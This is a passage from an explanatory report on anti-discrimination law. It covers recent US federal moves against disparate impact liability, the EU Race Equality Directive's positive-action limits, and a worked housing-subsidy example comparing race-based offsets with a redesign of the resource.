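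- **Federally funded programmes.** In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026, as did the Department of Education (2026) in July.
- **Credit.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that denies disparate impact claims under the credit act, with effect from July 21. It also restricts special purpose credit programmes, in which lenders may offer credit to disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which opposes the rule, says that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer them.
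- **Housing.** In January 2026, the housing department proposed withdrawing its 2013 rule on disparate impact and leaving the standard to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, as the NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, notes, and withdrawing the rule would not undo that decision.
- **Employment.** On June 30, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, as Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports. By October it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on disparate impact too.

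The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, explains the government's reasoning most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, a disparate impact matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination, an employer needs only a rational reason for a practice, and the worker has to identify an alternative that is just as effective.

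If courts applied this test to the housing subsidy, b would almost certainly lose. Equal shares lower average income from 365 to 352.5, so they are less effective than giving every subsidy to w. Even in the Los Angeles simulations, where giving minority groups priority lowered the success rate by 0.02 percentage points, the city could argue that the alternative was slightly worse. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a worker does not win if the difference in cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

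Offsetting the difference by race would be even harder. The office says race-conscious remedies are allowed only for specific, identified instances of past discrimination. It criticizes the EEOC for encouraging employers to consider the effects of discrimination by others. The city in the housing example would be considering those same kinds of effects.

Hiding race from a moderation-breaking rule might not help, because its designer still uses race in training to steer the result. The office treats neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. This point is not settled, because the office relies partly on a dissent. The dissent was from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld.

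The opinion also does not change the statute or the Supreme Court's precedents, so private disparate impact claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (2026) points out. The office's reading of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established these claims, is strained because the Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers that there was still a serious risk of intentional discrimination. However, the Court adopted a similar test for voting rights in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), so it may come to agree with the office about employment.

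For now, decision-makers get mixed signals. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal funds check the racial impact of their neutral criteria. That advice is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes this impact irrelevant to liability. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers are similarly unsure whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

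### Positive action in the European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers housing and education as well as jobs. Under the directive, an apparently neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, regardless of intent, unless the decision-maker can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. That test is harder to meet than having a rational reason. Because the wording refers to disadvantage in general, it could plausibly cover a programme that does less good for one group, though a claimant would still have to persuade a court to read it that way.

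The directive also allows, but does not require, member states to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has set limits on such positive action in cases about sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. A fixed split of 40% and 60% looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. A city would be safer if it gave members of b some extra weight but still considered each applicant individually, although it is uncertain how far these employment cases apply to race and housing.

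The city may also lack the data it needs to measure the unequal gains and offset them. EU data protection law restricts the processing of information about racial or ethnic origin, and some member states collect very little of it.

### Changing the resource instead

Much of this conflict goes away if the resource can be changed so that it works equally well for both groups. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low levels more often in Black patients than in white ones. The sensible response is to make a device that reads all skin tones accurately, rather than to give Black patients more oximeters. A hospital can then use the same device on everyone.

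In the housing example, the fault lies with employers rather than the subsidy, so the city would have to add something, such as a placement service that matches subsidised residents with employers who pay fairly. Suppose this raised b's gain to 150 and left w's unchanged. If the service added a fifth to the cost of every subsidy, the same budget would reach about 42% of each group instead of 50%.

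| Programme with equal shares | Share of each group | Average gain in w / b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy alone | 50% | 75 / 50 | 45 |
| Subsidy with the service for everyone | 42% | 62.5 / 62.5 | 20 |
| Subsidy with the service for those who ask | 45% | 68 / 68 | 20 |

When everyone gets the service, the total gain is the same as with the subsidy alone, but the gap falls from 45 to 20. The last row assumes that only members of b ask for the service, because members of w don't need it. The city then saves money, and both groups gain more than when everyone gets the service. Members of w still gain less than with the subsidy alone, because fewer of them receive a subsidy.

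Opening the service to everyone also helps legally, because no one's chance of getting it depends on race. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. The city's position would be weaker if a court accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of neutral measures with a racial purpose, but offering everyone help finding a fair employer is very different from setting racial targets.

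Knowing what to change is the hard part. A placement service would not help if the obstacle were childcare or savings. The city would also have to check that the redesign worked. Under the earlier assumptions about how much incomes vary, a trial with 2,000 people that found no difference between the two gains would still be compatible with a true difference of up to 35 in either direction, which is most of the original 50.
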